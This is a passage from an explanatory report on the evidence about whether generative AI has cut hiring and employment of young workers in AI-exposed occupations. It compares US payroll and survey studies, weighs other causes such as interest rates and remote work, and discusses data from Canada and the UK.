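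The difference was among people who had just entered the labour force. Atkinson and Yamco measured the share of them who found work in their first month instead of becoming unemployed. For young people, this rate held steady in the occupations least exposed to AI but fell in the others. In the most exposed occupations, it has dropped by more than three percentage points since November 2023. That month was a peak, so the fall looks larger than it would in a comparison with an average year.

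The effect on national unemployment is small. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the employment share of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell from 16.4 to 15.5 per cent. People aged 20 to 24 make up about 9 per cent of the labour force, so if everyone behind that fall had become unemployed, the national rate would have risen by:

0.09 × 0.9 = 0.08 percentage points

Massenkoff and McCrory counted how many people aged 22 to 25 reported a job they had not held the month before. About 2 per cent a month started work in occupations with no exposure to AI, and that rate stayed steady. The rate for the most exposed occupations began to diverge in 2024 and fell by about half a percentage point. On average since ChatGPT's release, hiring of young people into exposed jobs was 14 per cent lower than in 2022, which is only just statistically significant. They found no fall among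 people over 25.

These figures are based on few people. In a linked sample of 3,000 people aged 22 to 25, a monthly rate of 2 per cent is 60 job starts, and a difference of half a percentage point is 15. Linking also loses anyone who moves house, as many young people do for a first job. Massenkoff and McCrory add that surveys may measure job changes less accurately than employment itself, and that the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken different ones or returned to education.

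Dominski's team also linked interviews. For each standard deviation of exposure, the number of young people entering an occupation from unemployment or from outside the labour force fell by 0.50 a month per 100 young workers (standard error 0.27). The number arriving from other occupations did not change. Among young people without a degree, entrants who had not been working fell by 1.04 (0.42) and leavers by 0.77 (0.61). Counting all entrants and leavers under 30, the net inflow fell by 0.37 a month. If that shortfall built up evenly over three years, it would reduce the number of young workers by about 7 per cent, close to the fall in the count. But the standard error on the net inflow is 0.53, so the match could be due to chance.

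All three analyses point to weaker hiring and not to layoffs, though all three use the same survey.

### Graduates and people who stop looking

Young people who stop looking for work are no longer counted in the unemployment rate. Suppose that of 100 young people who have finished their education, 80 have jobs, 8 are unemployed and 12 are outside the labour force. The unemployment rate is 8/88, or 9.1 per cent. If half of the unemployed stop looking, the rate falls to 4/84, or 4.8 per cent, although the same 80 people are working. The employment rate, the share of the whole group with a job, stays at 80 per cent, so it is the better measure here.

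Which young people seem to be struggling depends on the measure. The New York Fed put unemployment in June 2026 at 5.7 per cent for graduates aged 22 to 27 and 4.1 per cent for all workers, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). But the economists Adam Ozimek and Nathan Goldschlag found that many young people without degrees had stopped looking for work, which lowered their unemployment rate (*The job market for young people is brutal. Is AI to blame?*). When Ozimek and Goldschlag measured employment among everyone aged 25 and under except full-time students, those without degrees had fared worse than graduates.

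Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tested whether the summer of 2026 was unusually bad for new graduates. They used CPS records for people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree.

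They found no spike and no significant rise relative to either group. They then added the "sidelined unemployed", graduates who say they want a job but aren't searching. Including them raised recent graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but the rate still showed no significant increase in 2026. Recent graduates are a small part of the sample, so the result is better evidence against a sudden jump than against a slow deterioration.

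Comparing young graduates with young non-graduates could also miss an effect of AI. If AI has mainly reduced clerical hiring, as Dominski's figures suggest, it has hurt both groups, and the gap between them would not widen. The same objection applies to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, which treats rising unemployment in both groups as a sign that AI is probably not the cause. Comparing young graduates with older graduates avoids this problem.

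Graduates' difficulties also began too early for AI to be the only cause. According to Employ America, a research group, the gap between the employment rates of recent graduates and all workers peaked at 12.1 points in the summer of 2021. It narrowed by 0.6 points before ChatGPT's release and by another point in the year after it.

An average for all graduates could still hide problems in particular fields, and the CPS does not record what people studied. In *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) get around this by giving each college major an exposure score. They use the American Community Survey (ACS), a much larger yearly Census Bureau survey, to see which occupations a major's graduates usually enter, then average those occupations' exposure scores. A computer science graduate therefore counts as exposed even if they have never worked as a programmer.

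For graduates of the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, according to the Census Bureau's summary of *Graduating into Disruption*. Earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying sectors. These findings need not contradict Fairlie and Wu, because a graduate who takes a worse-paid job is not unemployed, and a fall in a few majors may not show in an average for all graduates. Smith (2026), in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, argues that AI has reduced demand for work that it does more efficiently than people.

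Government records of employers' hiring show a similar pattern by industry. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026) finds that hiring of early-career workers in exposed industries fell abruptly when ChatGPT was released, compared with hiring of older workers in the same industries. Some estimates also show trends changing around the start of the pandemic. An immediate fall is hard to explain by AI alone, since few employers could have reorganised work around a chatbot within weeks of its release.

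### What the payroll records show

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from payroll data. ADP handles payroll for firms that together employ more than 26 million US workers, so its records show whom each firm employs every month without interviewing anyone. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups by Eloundou's exposure score.

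Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three it grew by about 10 per cent. Comparing the two gives the study's main figure:

(1 − 0.11) ÷ (1 + 0.10) = 0.81

Young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19 per cent below what it would be if it had grown as fast as in less exposed jobs. The same calculation gave 15 per cent with data to July 2025. The figure is not a count of lost jobs, because some young people who would have joined an exposed occupation took less exposed work instead, which raises employment growth in the comparison group. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only 1.9 per cent. Older workers show no comparable gap.

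Brynjolfsson's team also measured hiring directly. They count a hire when a worker first appears at a firm and a separation when a worker disappears from it, then divide each year's totals by the number of workers at the start of the year. Separation rates fell after 2022 in both the most and the least exposed jobs, and among young workers they fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. The gap in hiring rates opened after 2022. This evidence is much stronger than that from the linked survey interviews, and the results are consistent.

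A general hiring slowdown could produce some of this gap without AI. Jobs exposed to AI more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later, and a hiring freeze affects people who haven't started yet. In response, Brynjolfsson's team reports a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where starting ages differ less.

The kind of AI use also seems to matter. The study used records of conversations with Claude to separate occupations in which people mostly hand over whole tasks from those in which they mostly work alongside the software. Each additional standard deviation of handing over tasks was associated with 9.8 per cent lower employment among the youngest workers (standard error 1.8). More use alongside the software was associated with no detectable change. The result held with later releases of the Claude data.

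Education is the biggest challenge to the finding. Without adjustments, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. After adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation, the fall was 9 points, with a standard error of 5. Brynjolfsson's team see the two figures as the ends of a range. The smaller one is right if something else hurt graduate jobs, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, and the larger one if a high share of graduates mainly indicates the kind of book knowledge that AI can replace.

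In firms with records back to 2018, young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs by mid-2020, then fell back to its starting level by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. It has since fallen by about another 17 points. If the decline were only a return to normal after the pandemic, it would have stopped in late 2022.

Comparisons within firms are less stable. They test whether a firm cut exposed young workers more than its other young workers in the same month, which removes the effect of anything that affects the whole firm. The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a fall of 11.7 log points for the most exposed fifth. With improved occupation codes, newer data and the same rules for including firms, the fall is 5.3 points and no longer statistically significant. For the next most exposed fifth, the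 estimated fall changed less, from 10.5 to 12.8 points.

### Comparing payroll records with official surveys

The study's firms are ADP clients rather than a random sample of employers. They include too many manufacturers and wholesalers, too few shops and restaurants, and hardly any businesses with fewer than ten employees. The sample is also weighted towards work exposed to AI. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which tracks a similar set of firms every month, 38.3 per cent of workers are in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 6.4 per cent are in the least exposed fifth.

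Brynjolfsson's team therefore tried to reproduce their results with official surveys, but the CPS was too small. In a typical month it includes 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25, and 30 to 63 customer service representatives of that age. Chance alone typically moves a count of 35 people by about 17 per cent, and the CPS estimates for single occupations often swing by 20 per cent or more from one month to the next.

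The ACS is large enough for the comparison, but its latest year is 2024. From 2022 to 2024, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, with a 95 per cent interval from −5.5 to +1.1. In the payroll data, the gap over the same period was 13.2 points, well outside that interval. Limiting the ACS to full-time civilian employees, to match the payroll sample, leaves a gap of 1.9 points, so part-time and self-employed workers don't explain the difference between the two sources.

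The table shows where the two sources disagree. Gaps are in percentage points, and a negative number means the most exposed jobs did worse.

| Sector | Share of young workers, payroll (%) | Share of young workers, ACS (%) | Gap, payroll | Gap, ACS | 95% interval, ACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | 34.0 | 21.5 | −23.1 | −21.3 | −35.3 to −7.2 |
| Goods-producing industries | 22.9 | 19.5 | −3.7 | +5.7 | −2.3 to +13.6 |
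| Trade, transport and utilities | 18.1 | 20.8 | −10.9 | −4.9 | −14.2 to +4.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | 15.5 | 24.4 | −7.4 | +24.5 | +10.4 to +38.6 |
| Leisure and other services | 9.6 | 13.7 | −8.0 | −1.5 | −14.1 to +11.1 |

The ACS and the payroll data agree closely in professional, information and financial services, where people use AI most heavily, although the ACS interval is wide enough to include a gap a third as large. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers did much better than others in the ACS and slightly worse in the payroll data.

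ADP's mix of clients explains little of the gap. ADP has too many clients in the sector with the largest gap and too few in education and health. But if the payroll sectors had the ACS's shares of young workers, their average gap would shrink only from about 13 points to about 11. Most of the gap lies within sectors, especially education, health and public administration.

The ACS weights explain somewhat more. For 2024 the Census Bureau changed its estimates of immigration, which changed respondents' weights. The change particularly affected people who live in someone else's household, such as a parent's or a flatmate's. Among young workers, 73 per cent of those in the least exposed jobs live this way, compared with 62 per cent in the most exposed, and the average weight of the first group fell by more. The ACS may therefore understate employment growth in the least exposed jobs, which would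 make growth in the exposed ones look stronger by comparison.

To test this, Brynjolfsson's team counted respondents without weights. The overall gap for full-time employees grew from 1.9 to 4.2 points, and the advantage of exposed jobs in education, health and public administration shrank from 24.5 to 11.2 points. Raw counts can also mislead, because they change when some groups become less willing to answer. Even if they are right, about 9 of the 13 points remain unexplained.

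Young people may also have moved to employers outside the payroll sample. If exposed graduates who would once have joined a large firm now join small or new ones, the sample shows a loss that did not happen nationally. Brynjolfsson's team found similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but that doesn't rule out this possibility, because ADP's clients tend to be larger than the average employer. The team concludes that the direction of the change is consistent across sources, while its size seems specific to the ADP sample.

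More recent CPS figures narrow the disagreement a little. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, the number of workers under 30 in Dominski's data fell by 9.3 log points in the most exposed quarter of occupations and rose by 3.0 in the least exposed quarter, an unadjusted gap of about 12 points. This falls between the payroll gaps in June 2026, which were 18 to 19 points for ages 22 to 25 and 5 to 7 points for ages 26 to 30. ACS data stop in 2024, so they can't yet show whether the ACS gap has also widened.

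## Separating AI from other causes

Payroll records and household surveys both show young people losing ground in exposed occupations. Most of those occupations are office jobs, but AI was not the only thing that changed office work after 2021. The pandemic hiring boom ended, interest rates rose, technology firms cut back and many people kept working from home. Brookings notes that occupations also differ in their exposure to tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers. The effects of any of these could be mistaken for effects of AI.

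Researchers can test whether another cause explains an apparent AI effect by leaving out the workers most affected by that cause and checking whether the effect remains. They can also control for the other cause in a regression, but this removes only the part of its influence that their measure captures, so a poor measure can make a real cause seem unimportant.

### The end of the pandemic hiring boom

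If employers hired too many office workers in 2020 and 2021, jobs exposed to AI should have started to get worse as soon as the hiring boom ended, and stopped getting worse once they were back to normal. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Morgan Frank and colleagues found this pattern in claims for unemployment benefit. They compared the number of people claiming benefit with the number employed in each of 22 broad occupational groups in each state, for every month from January 2015 to October 2025.

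The risk of claiming unemployment benefits is usually 20 to 80 per cent lower in work exposed to AI than in unexposed work. The gap grew during the pandemic, began to shrink in early 2022, and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. In the most exposed groups, the risk started rising months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and levelled off at about its pre-pandemic level. An earlier AI tool is unlikely to have caused the rise. GitHub Copilot, which completes computer code, became publicly available in June 2022, but the risk also rose for clerks, lawyers and engineers.

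Benefit claims leave out most people looking for a first job, so Frank and colleagues also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. People who graduated in 2021 or later entered jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier graduates, and the gap opened before late 2022.

Young people's relative employment in exposed jobs fits only the first half of the prediction. In the payroll records, it returned to its pre-pandemic level in late 2022 but then kept falling. Dominski and colleagues also compared occupations only with others in the same broad group, such as one clerical job with another, which removes anything that affected a whole type of office work. In this comparison, the fall in workers under 30 was 9.7 log points per standard deviation of exposure (standard error 3.3), compared with 8.2 in their main estimate. A general retreat from office hiring can't explain this fall, although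 overhiring in particular occupations still could.

### Higher interest rates

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). If higher rates caused the fall in entry-level jobs, hiring should have slowed from the spring of 2022, mostly in industries sensitive to borrowing costs.

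*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) analyses 238 million US job adverts. Adverts for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. About 38 per cent of workers in those occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with under 2 per cent in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet, both economists at Google, think these industries are especially sensitive to interest rates. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, also finds little sign in job adverts of a separate fall in labour demand due to AI.

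A hiring freeze can also make comparisons between age groups misleading, because it can look like a loss of jobs only among the young. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and for a year its employers neither hire nor dismiss anyone. After that year, the 22-to-25 group contains people of only three ages and is 25 per cent smaller. The 26-to-30 group stays the same size because last year's 25-year-olds have joined it. However, interest rates could explain a gap between young workers in more and less exposed jobs only if they slowed hiring more in the exposed jobs.

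The evidence conflicts on whether interest rates explain the apparent effect of AI. Frank and colleagues include two terms in one regression, AI exposure after ChatGPT's release and AI exposure multiplied by the interest rate. The post-ChatGPT term is large and highly significant on its own, but insignificant once the interest-rate term is included. However, interest rates were close to zero in 2020 and 2021, when exposed jobs did unusually well because people could do them from home. The interest-rate term may therefore reflect the end of the pandemic as well as the cost of borrowing.

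Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, used an existing measure of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. Occupations exposed to AI are less sensitive than others on average. Construction, for example, is highly sensitive but has little exposure to AI. Controlling for this measure only narrows the payroll gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. But the measure is based on interest-rate changes before 2020, which affected employment mainly in industries that produce goods, and it doesn't distinguish young workers from older ones. It could therefore easily miss how the 2022 rate increases affected graduate hiring at software firms.

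Of these studies, only Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* estimates how much of the fall in young people's employment might be due to interest rates. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Tucker estimated how each industry responds to unexpected changes in interest rates and found that exposed industries are not particularly sensitive to them. Monetary policy may account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young employment by mid-2025, or at most about three percentage points if that share applies to the 12 per cent, but it does not explain the sudden drop in hiring.

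### The contraction of technology firms

Technology firms grew quickly during the pandemic and began to shrink in late 2022, just as ChatGPT came out. A tax change that took effect in 2022 also stopped US firms from immediately deducting the cost of developing software. If these were the main causes, the losses should be among programmers and in technology firms, with little change elsewhere.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the payroll gap for workers aged 22 to 25, and leaving out technology firms narrows it only slightly. In the CPS, Dominski and colleagues found a fall in workers under 30 of 8.2 log points, or 8.5 without computer and mathematical occupations. Controlling for the industries in which each occupation's workers are employed lowers the fall from 8.2 to 6.6, so differences between industries could account for about a fifth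 of it.

Frank and colleagues found that unemployment benefit claims in computer occupations rose in a few states, including California and Washington, after ChatGPT's release. Those two states have many large technology firms, so the timing fits both AI and other causes affecting the technology industry.

### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that remote work explains the fall in junior hiring better than AI does, because employers may find it harder to supervise and train beginners who work from home, and so prefer experienced applicants. Across 683 occupations, they found a rank correlation of 0.77 between AI exposure and the share of job adverts that offered remote work. They then studied 243 million new hires, mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and 407 million job adverts from four English-speaking countries between 2017 and 2025.

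With AI exposure alone in the regression, the junior share of new hires fell by 1.34 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure. With remote work alone, it fell by 1.69 points. With both together, the estimates were 0.41 for AI and 1.42 for remote work. The relationship between these figures is:

AI estimate alone = AI estimate with both + (remote-work estimate with both × overlap)

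−1.34 ≈ −0.41 + (−1.42 × 0.65)

The four estimates imply that remote work rises by about 0.65 standard deviations for each standard deviation of AI exposure. By this calculation, remote work accounts for about 70 per cent of what had looked like an effect of AI.

Lambert and Schindler also matched firms with similar exposure to both AI and remote work, and compared those that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 with those that had not. The junior share of hires later fell by about 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points more at the firms that had advertised remote jobs. A fall in that share doesn't show whether fewer young people have jobs. Lambert and Schindler also cite an estimate by Natalia Emanuel and colleagues that remote work explains 64 per cent of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since 2019.

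Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the same remote-work measure into their payroll regression, and the gap for young workers shrank only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. They also copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in the young share of new hires. They attribute the disagreement mainly to the data. Their study uses employers' pay records and workers' ages, while Lambert and Schindler's uses online profiles and a commercial firm's coding of seniority. The payroll gap also appears in occupations that people can rarely do from home, including exposed jobs such as bank tellers and receptionists.

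Household survey evidence lies between the two. Since October 2022, CPS interviewers have asked people whether they worked from home in the survey week and for how many hours. Dominski and colleagues controlled for the answers. The table shows the estimated fall in workers under 30 for each standard deviation increase in exposure.

| Control | Fall (log points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 | 1.9 |
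| Change in the share working from home | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| Share working from home at the start | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Both | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| Measures based on hours worked from home | 4.4 | 2.7 |

At least half of the fall remains in every version, but the last estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Remote work could therefore explain up to about half of the fall. The change in working from home is also an imperfect control because AI may have affected it. If firms replaced remote clerks with software, controlling for this change would remove some of AI's effect from the estimate.

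Remote work and AI may not be separate causes. David Deming suggests in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (Forked Lightning) that the pandemic split junior jobs into routine tasks that a machine could read. If so, remote work made it easier to use AI later, and no regression could separate their effects.

### The supply of graduates

A growing number of graduates would increase competition for graduate jobs, which should lower pay and, if anything, increase the number of young people in those jobs. The payroll records instead show fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI and little difference in base pay. A more plausible explanation than the growing number of graduates is that the pandemic disrupted students' education and made recent graduates less attractive to employers.

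A problem that affects all graduates would not explain the similar gap in payroll employment between more and less AI-exposed jobs that rarely require a degree, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues find up to age 30. But in occupations where more than 70 per cent of workers are graduates, young people's employment fell overall and differed little by exposure, which fits such a problem.

Frank and colleagues also used university syllabuses to measure how much of each graduate's education covered work that language models can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more of this material found jobs faster, and those who entered highly exposed occupations started on higher pay. This is hard to reconcile with AI replacing the work they had trained for. But the syllabuses stop in 2017, the pay figures are a company's estimates, and the study leaves out graduates who found no job within three years.

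Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the payroll gap, but the control may remove part of AI's effect along with the effect of disrupted schooling. Suppose young employment falls by 10 per cent in occupations that rely on book knowledge, which employ mostly graduates. The employment figures would be the same whether AI or disrupted schooling caused the fall. A regression that compares only occupations with similar shares of graduates would find almost no gap, even if AI caused the whole fall. Without that control, the fall would be attributed to AI, even if disrupted schooling caused all of it.

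The graduate shares date from 2017, so AI can't have changed them, but they overlap little between more and less exposed occupations. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 per cent graduates, and more data of the same kind would not solve this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put more weight on their finding that employment of young workers fell where people hand whole tasks to AI but not where they work alongside it, because disrupted schooling, remote work and interest rates would not be expected to cause that difference.

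### Earlier recessions

Young workers in jobs exposed to AI may do badly whenever hiring is weak. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tested this by applying today's exposure scores to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, which predate generative AI. They used employers' records from 21 states to compare people aged 22 to 24 with people aged 35 to 44, in the most exposed fifth of industries and in all others. The table shows changes in employment in log points, from the year before each downturn to about three years after it began. The recent period runs from the year ending September 2022 to the end of 2025.

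| | 2001 | 2008–09 | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Young, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Older, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Older, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| Relative change for young exposed workers | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

The last row is the gap between exposed and other industries for young workers, minus the same gap for older workers. It is almost the same in all three periods, so a fall of this size can happen without generative AI. But such a fall is unusual outside a recession. Across 30 overlapping three-year periods between 2004 and 2019 that did not include the recession, nearly all the results were between −8.4 and +8.3.

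One difference in the recent period is that older workers' employment in exposed industries did not fall as it had in the two recessions. That fits AI replacing beginners, but the increase of 2.3 points is too small to distinguish from zero. Meng and Chen also randomly reassigned the exposure scores among industries in the same broad sector, and about 12 per cent of the random versions gave a result as extreme as the real one. The pattern may therefore reflect conditions in sectors such as finance or information more than AI exposure. Their measure of sensitivity to interest rates was too weak to rule out monetary policy as a cause.

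The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* also finds that the business cycle matters most, but it attributes a meaningful share of young people's recent difficulties to growing demand for AI skills in job adverts, which raises the requirements for a first job.

### What timing can show

The early part of the fall came too soon for AI to be the main cause. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that almost half of the fall in employment of young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for large companies. At the end of that year, fewer than 10 per cent of large firms were planning to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months. Employers could have stopped hiring in anticipation of AI, but Frank and colleagues cite an experiment in which employers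 who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of what it could automate without changing their hiring plans. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for whatever affected each firm as a whole, the fall becomes significant only in 2024, and they attribute the earlier losses at least partly to other causes.

The later part of the fall is harder to attribute to interest rates. Rates stopped rising in the summer of 2023 and later came down, yet the payroll gap widened from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. A single cut in hiring affects payrolls gradually, but if 6 per cent of young workers leave each month, about 90 per cent of the effect of a cut made in spring 2022 would have appeared by spring 2025. If 3 per cent leave each month, only about two thirds would have appeared by then, so slow turnover could explain some of the later widening.

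The change appears even later in the CPS. Meng and Chen found that, compared with the first ten months of 2022, the relative employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was on average 1.8 log points lower between ChatGPT's release and June 2025 (standard error 4.0) and 12.7 points lower between July 2025 and September 2026 (standard error 5.6). The larger estimate depends heavily on weighting, falling to 2.0 points when every combination of occupation, state and month counts equally. The number of young people in exposed occupations barely changed, so the gap comes from growth among other workers.

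The gap's late widening is evidence against causes that fade, such as the end of a hiring boom or a rise in interest rates. Lasting causes could still explain it, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues name AI, remote work and pandemic schooling as the remaining candidates.

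## Repeating the test in other countries

ChatGPT reached workers in Toronto, Copenhagen and Paris at about the same time as workers in New York, but their countries have different interest rates, hiring rules and numbers of people looking for work. If outcomes worsen for young people in exposed jobs wherever people use AI, purely American causes, such as the 2022 tax change on software costs, become less likely, whereas a decline only in the United States would make AI a less likely cause.

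Repeating the test in other countries has limited power to separate the effects of AI from other causes, because several of those causes were also international. The pandemic closed schools and sent office workers home across the rich world, and most central banks raised interest rates in 2022. AI use also varies between countries. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarises a survey of firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia in which American firms had gone furthest in adopting AI. A smaller effect abroad could therefore reflect less use of AI.

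### Canada

Canada has the closest equivalent to the US test. Statistics Canada's monthly Labour Force Survey is a household survey that follows people from month to month, as the CPS does. People whose only job search is looking at adverts count as unemployed in the Canadian survey but as outside the labour force in the CPS.

The Bank of Canada's *Early signs of AI-driven adjustments in Canada's labour market* (2026) uses these records to compare workers by exposure. Its exposure score, GENOE, reflects both what AI can do and the ethical and legal limits on using it. Judges have a low score, for instance, because people would object to AI deciding cases even if it could. The average score in 2025 was 0.29 out of 1.

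The table shows the estimated difference, in percentage points, between a job with a score of 1 and a job with a score of 0.

| | Average 2015–19 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being unemployed | 1.9 | 2.8 | +0.9 |
| Chance that an unemployed person finds a job | −2.2 | −13.9 | −11.7 |
| Chance that an employed person becomes unemployed | 0.0 | 0.1 | +0.1 |

No one works in a job at either extreme, so the Bank treats these gaps as upper bounds. If one occupation's exposure score is 0.3 higher than another's, its unemployment rate would rise by about 0.27 percentage points more. That is close to the better US estimates of 0.2 to 0.3 points for more exposed jobs, but the exposure scales differ, so the match could be a coincidence. As in the United States, the rise comes from slower job finding, not layoffs.

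The rows of the table are not very consistent with each other. Suppose 1 per cent of workers in unexposed jobs lose them each month and 30 per cent of the unemployed find work. By the steady-state formula, the gaps in the last two rows would widen the unemployment gap by about 2.9 points, roughly three times the measured 0.9. With a lower job-finding rate, the mismatch would be larger. Some unemployed people from exposed jobs may have stopped looking for work, which would lower the unemployment rate for that group. The job-finding estimate is also probably less reliable than the job-loss estimate, because it comes only from unemployed people, a small part of the sample.

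Canada's exposed workers already had higher unemployment than other workers before the pandemic, whereas exposed workers in the United States had much lower unemployment. The choice of score probably explains much of this difference. GENOE's most exposed jobs are mainly clerical, such as data entry clerks, receptionists and payroll clerks, while software developers and other well-paid graduates also rank high on the US scores. A slump in the software industry should therefore distort the Canadian comparison less. But older kinds of software were already replacing clerical work, and the Bank of Canada compares only two periods, 2015–19 and 2025, so some of the deterioration could have happened before ChatGPT's release. The Bank lists the pandemic, a surge in immigration and changes in world trade as other influences, and calls its results early signals.

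Employment nevertheless generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whatever an occupation's exposure to AI, according to *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a Statistics Canada study. The unemployment rate can rise while employment grows if the labour force grows faster than the number of jobs. Suppose an occupation has 940 people in work and 60 unemployed, a rate of 6 per cent. If its labour force grows by 6 per cent and its jobs by 4 per cent, it will have about 978 people in work and 82 unemployed, a rate of 7.8 per cent.

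### Young Canadians

Young people in Canada have fared much worse in the job market than the population as a whole. Unemployment among 15- to 24-year-olds reached 14.6 per cent in September 2025, the highest since 2010 outside the pandemic, according to Statistics Canada (2026). It fell to 13.3 per cent by the end of the year but rose back above 14 per cent in February 2026, after youth employment fell by 64,000 in two months. The Centre for the Study of Living Standards (CSLS 2026) attributes more than 89 per cent of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring and the rest to job losses.

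Slow hiring alone does not point to AI, so it helps to check whether hiring slowed more in jobs exposed to AI. Statistics Canada examined this in 2026 and found little sign that AI was responsible for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, as the news site Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

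A fall in hiring in less exposed jobs shows that something other than AI was reducing hiring, but AI may still have had an effect. If youth hiring fell by 20 per cent in less exposed jobs and 30 per cent in exposed ones, a general cause would explain most of the decline, and AI could explain the remaining ten percentage points. The comparison can also hide harm from AI if young people who can't get office jobs compete for less exposed ones.

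Job adverts support the view that the general slowdown mattered most. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, finds that Canadian adverts for exposed occupations are still weaker than before the pandemic, but that since mid-2023 they have moved much like adverts in other fields. Any damage specific to exposed jobs therefore came early, when few employers used generative AI. This is the biggest difference from the US payroll records, in which the gap for young workers was still widening in 2026. But an advert may be for a worker of any age, so employers could replace beginners with experienced applicants without changing the number of adverts.

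Canada also offers a rough check on whether high interest rates explain the weak hiring of young people. According to *Structural change*, by the Bank of Canada's governor, Macklem (2026), the bank's rate was 2.25 per cent at the start of 2026. This was well below the US rate. If expensive borrowing were still the main obstacle, youth hiring should have been recovering sooner in Canada than in the United States. It was not, but Macklem also describes an economy adjusting to US protectionism, which could have offset the benefit of lower rates.

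The survey may miss some of the young people affected. Statistics Canada does not assign an occupation to unemployed people who have never worked or who last worked more than a year ago. CSLS finds that long spells of youth unemployment can now last almost a year, more than twice as long as in 2023. As these spells lengthen, more young people drop out of comparisons by occupation, which would make jobs exposed to AI look better than they are.

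### The United Kingdom

British researchers have a bigger problem, because too few households answer the UK's Labour Force Survey. Its response rate fell to about 17 per cent in the third quarter of 2023. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) suspended the survey's estimates in October 2023 and for some months published substitutes based on payroll and benefit records. It resumed the survey estimates in February 2024 with new weights, and has since added households and more face-to-face interviews to rebuild the sample.

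If two surveys approach the same number of households and 67 per cent answer one but 17 per cent answer the other, the second has a standard error about twice as large, so an effect of AI would have to be about twice as big for researchers to detect it. People who answer may also differ from those who don't, and new weights correct only for characteristics the ONS knows, such as age and region. A British comparison that starts in 2022 and ends in 2024 or later could show a shift between occupations that never happened, because both the sample and the weights changed during that period.

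The ONS has been developing a replacement, the Transformed Labour Force Survey, which people mostly fill in online. In 2025 it planned to switch in November 2026 at the earliest, or else in 2027. The switch will create a new break in the series, probably larger than those from the January revisions in the CPS, because the questions and the way people answer them will also change. Researchers will need both surveys to run side by side for a period to tell real changes from the effects of the new method.

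The official British pay figure, average weekly earnings, avoids these problems because it comes from employers rather than households. Each month the ONS asks about 9,000 employers for their total pay bill and number of employees, then divides the first by the second. The result is a mean that includes part-time workers, so it is closer to the US payroll figure than to the CPS median. The monthly survey doesn't collect data on occupation, so it can't be used to tell whether pay in exposed jobs is falling behind. An annual ONS survey of employers records occupation for about 1 per cent of employee jobs.

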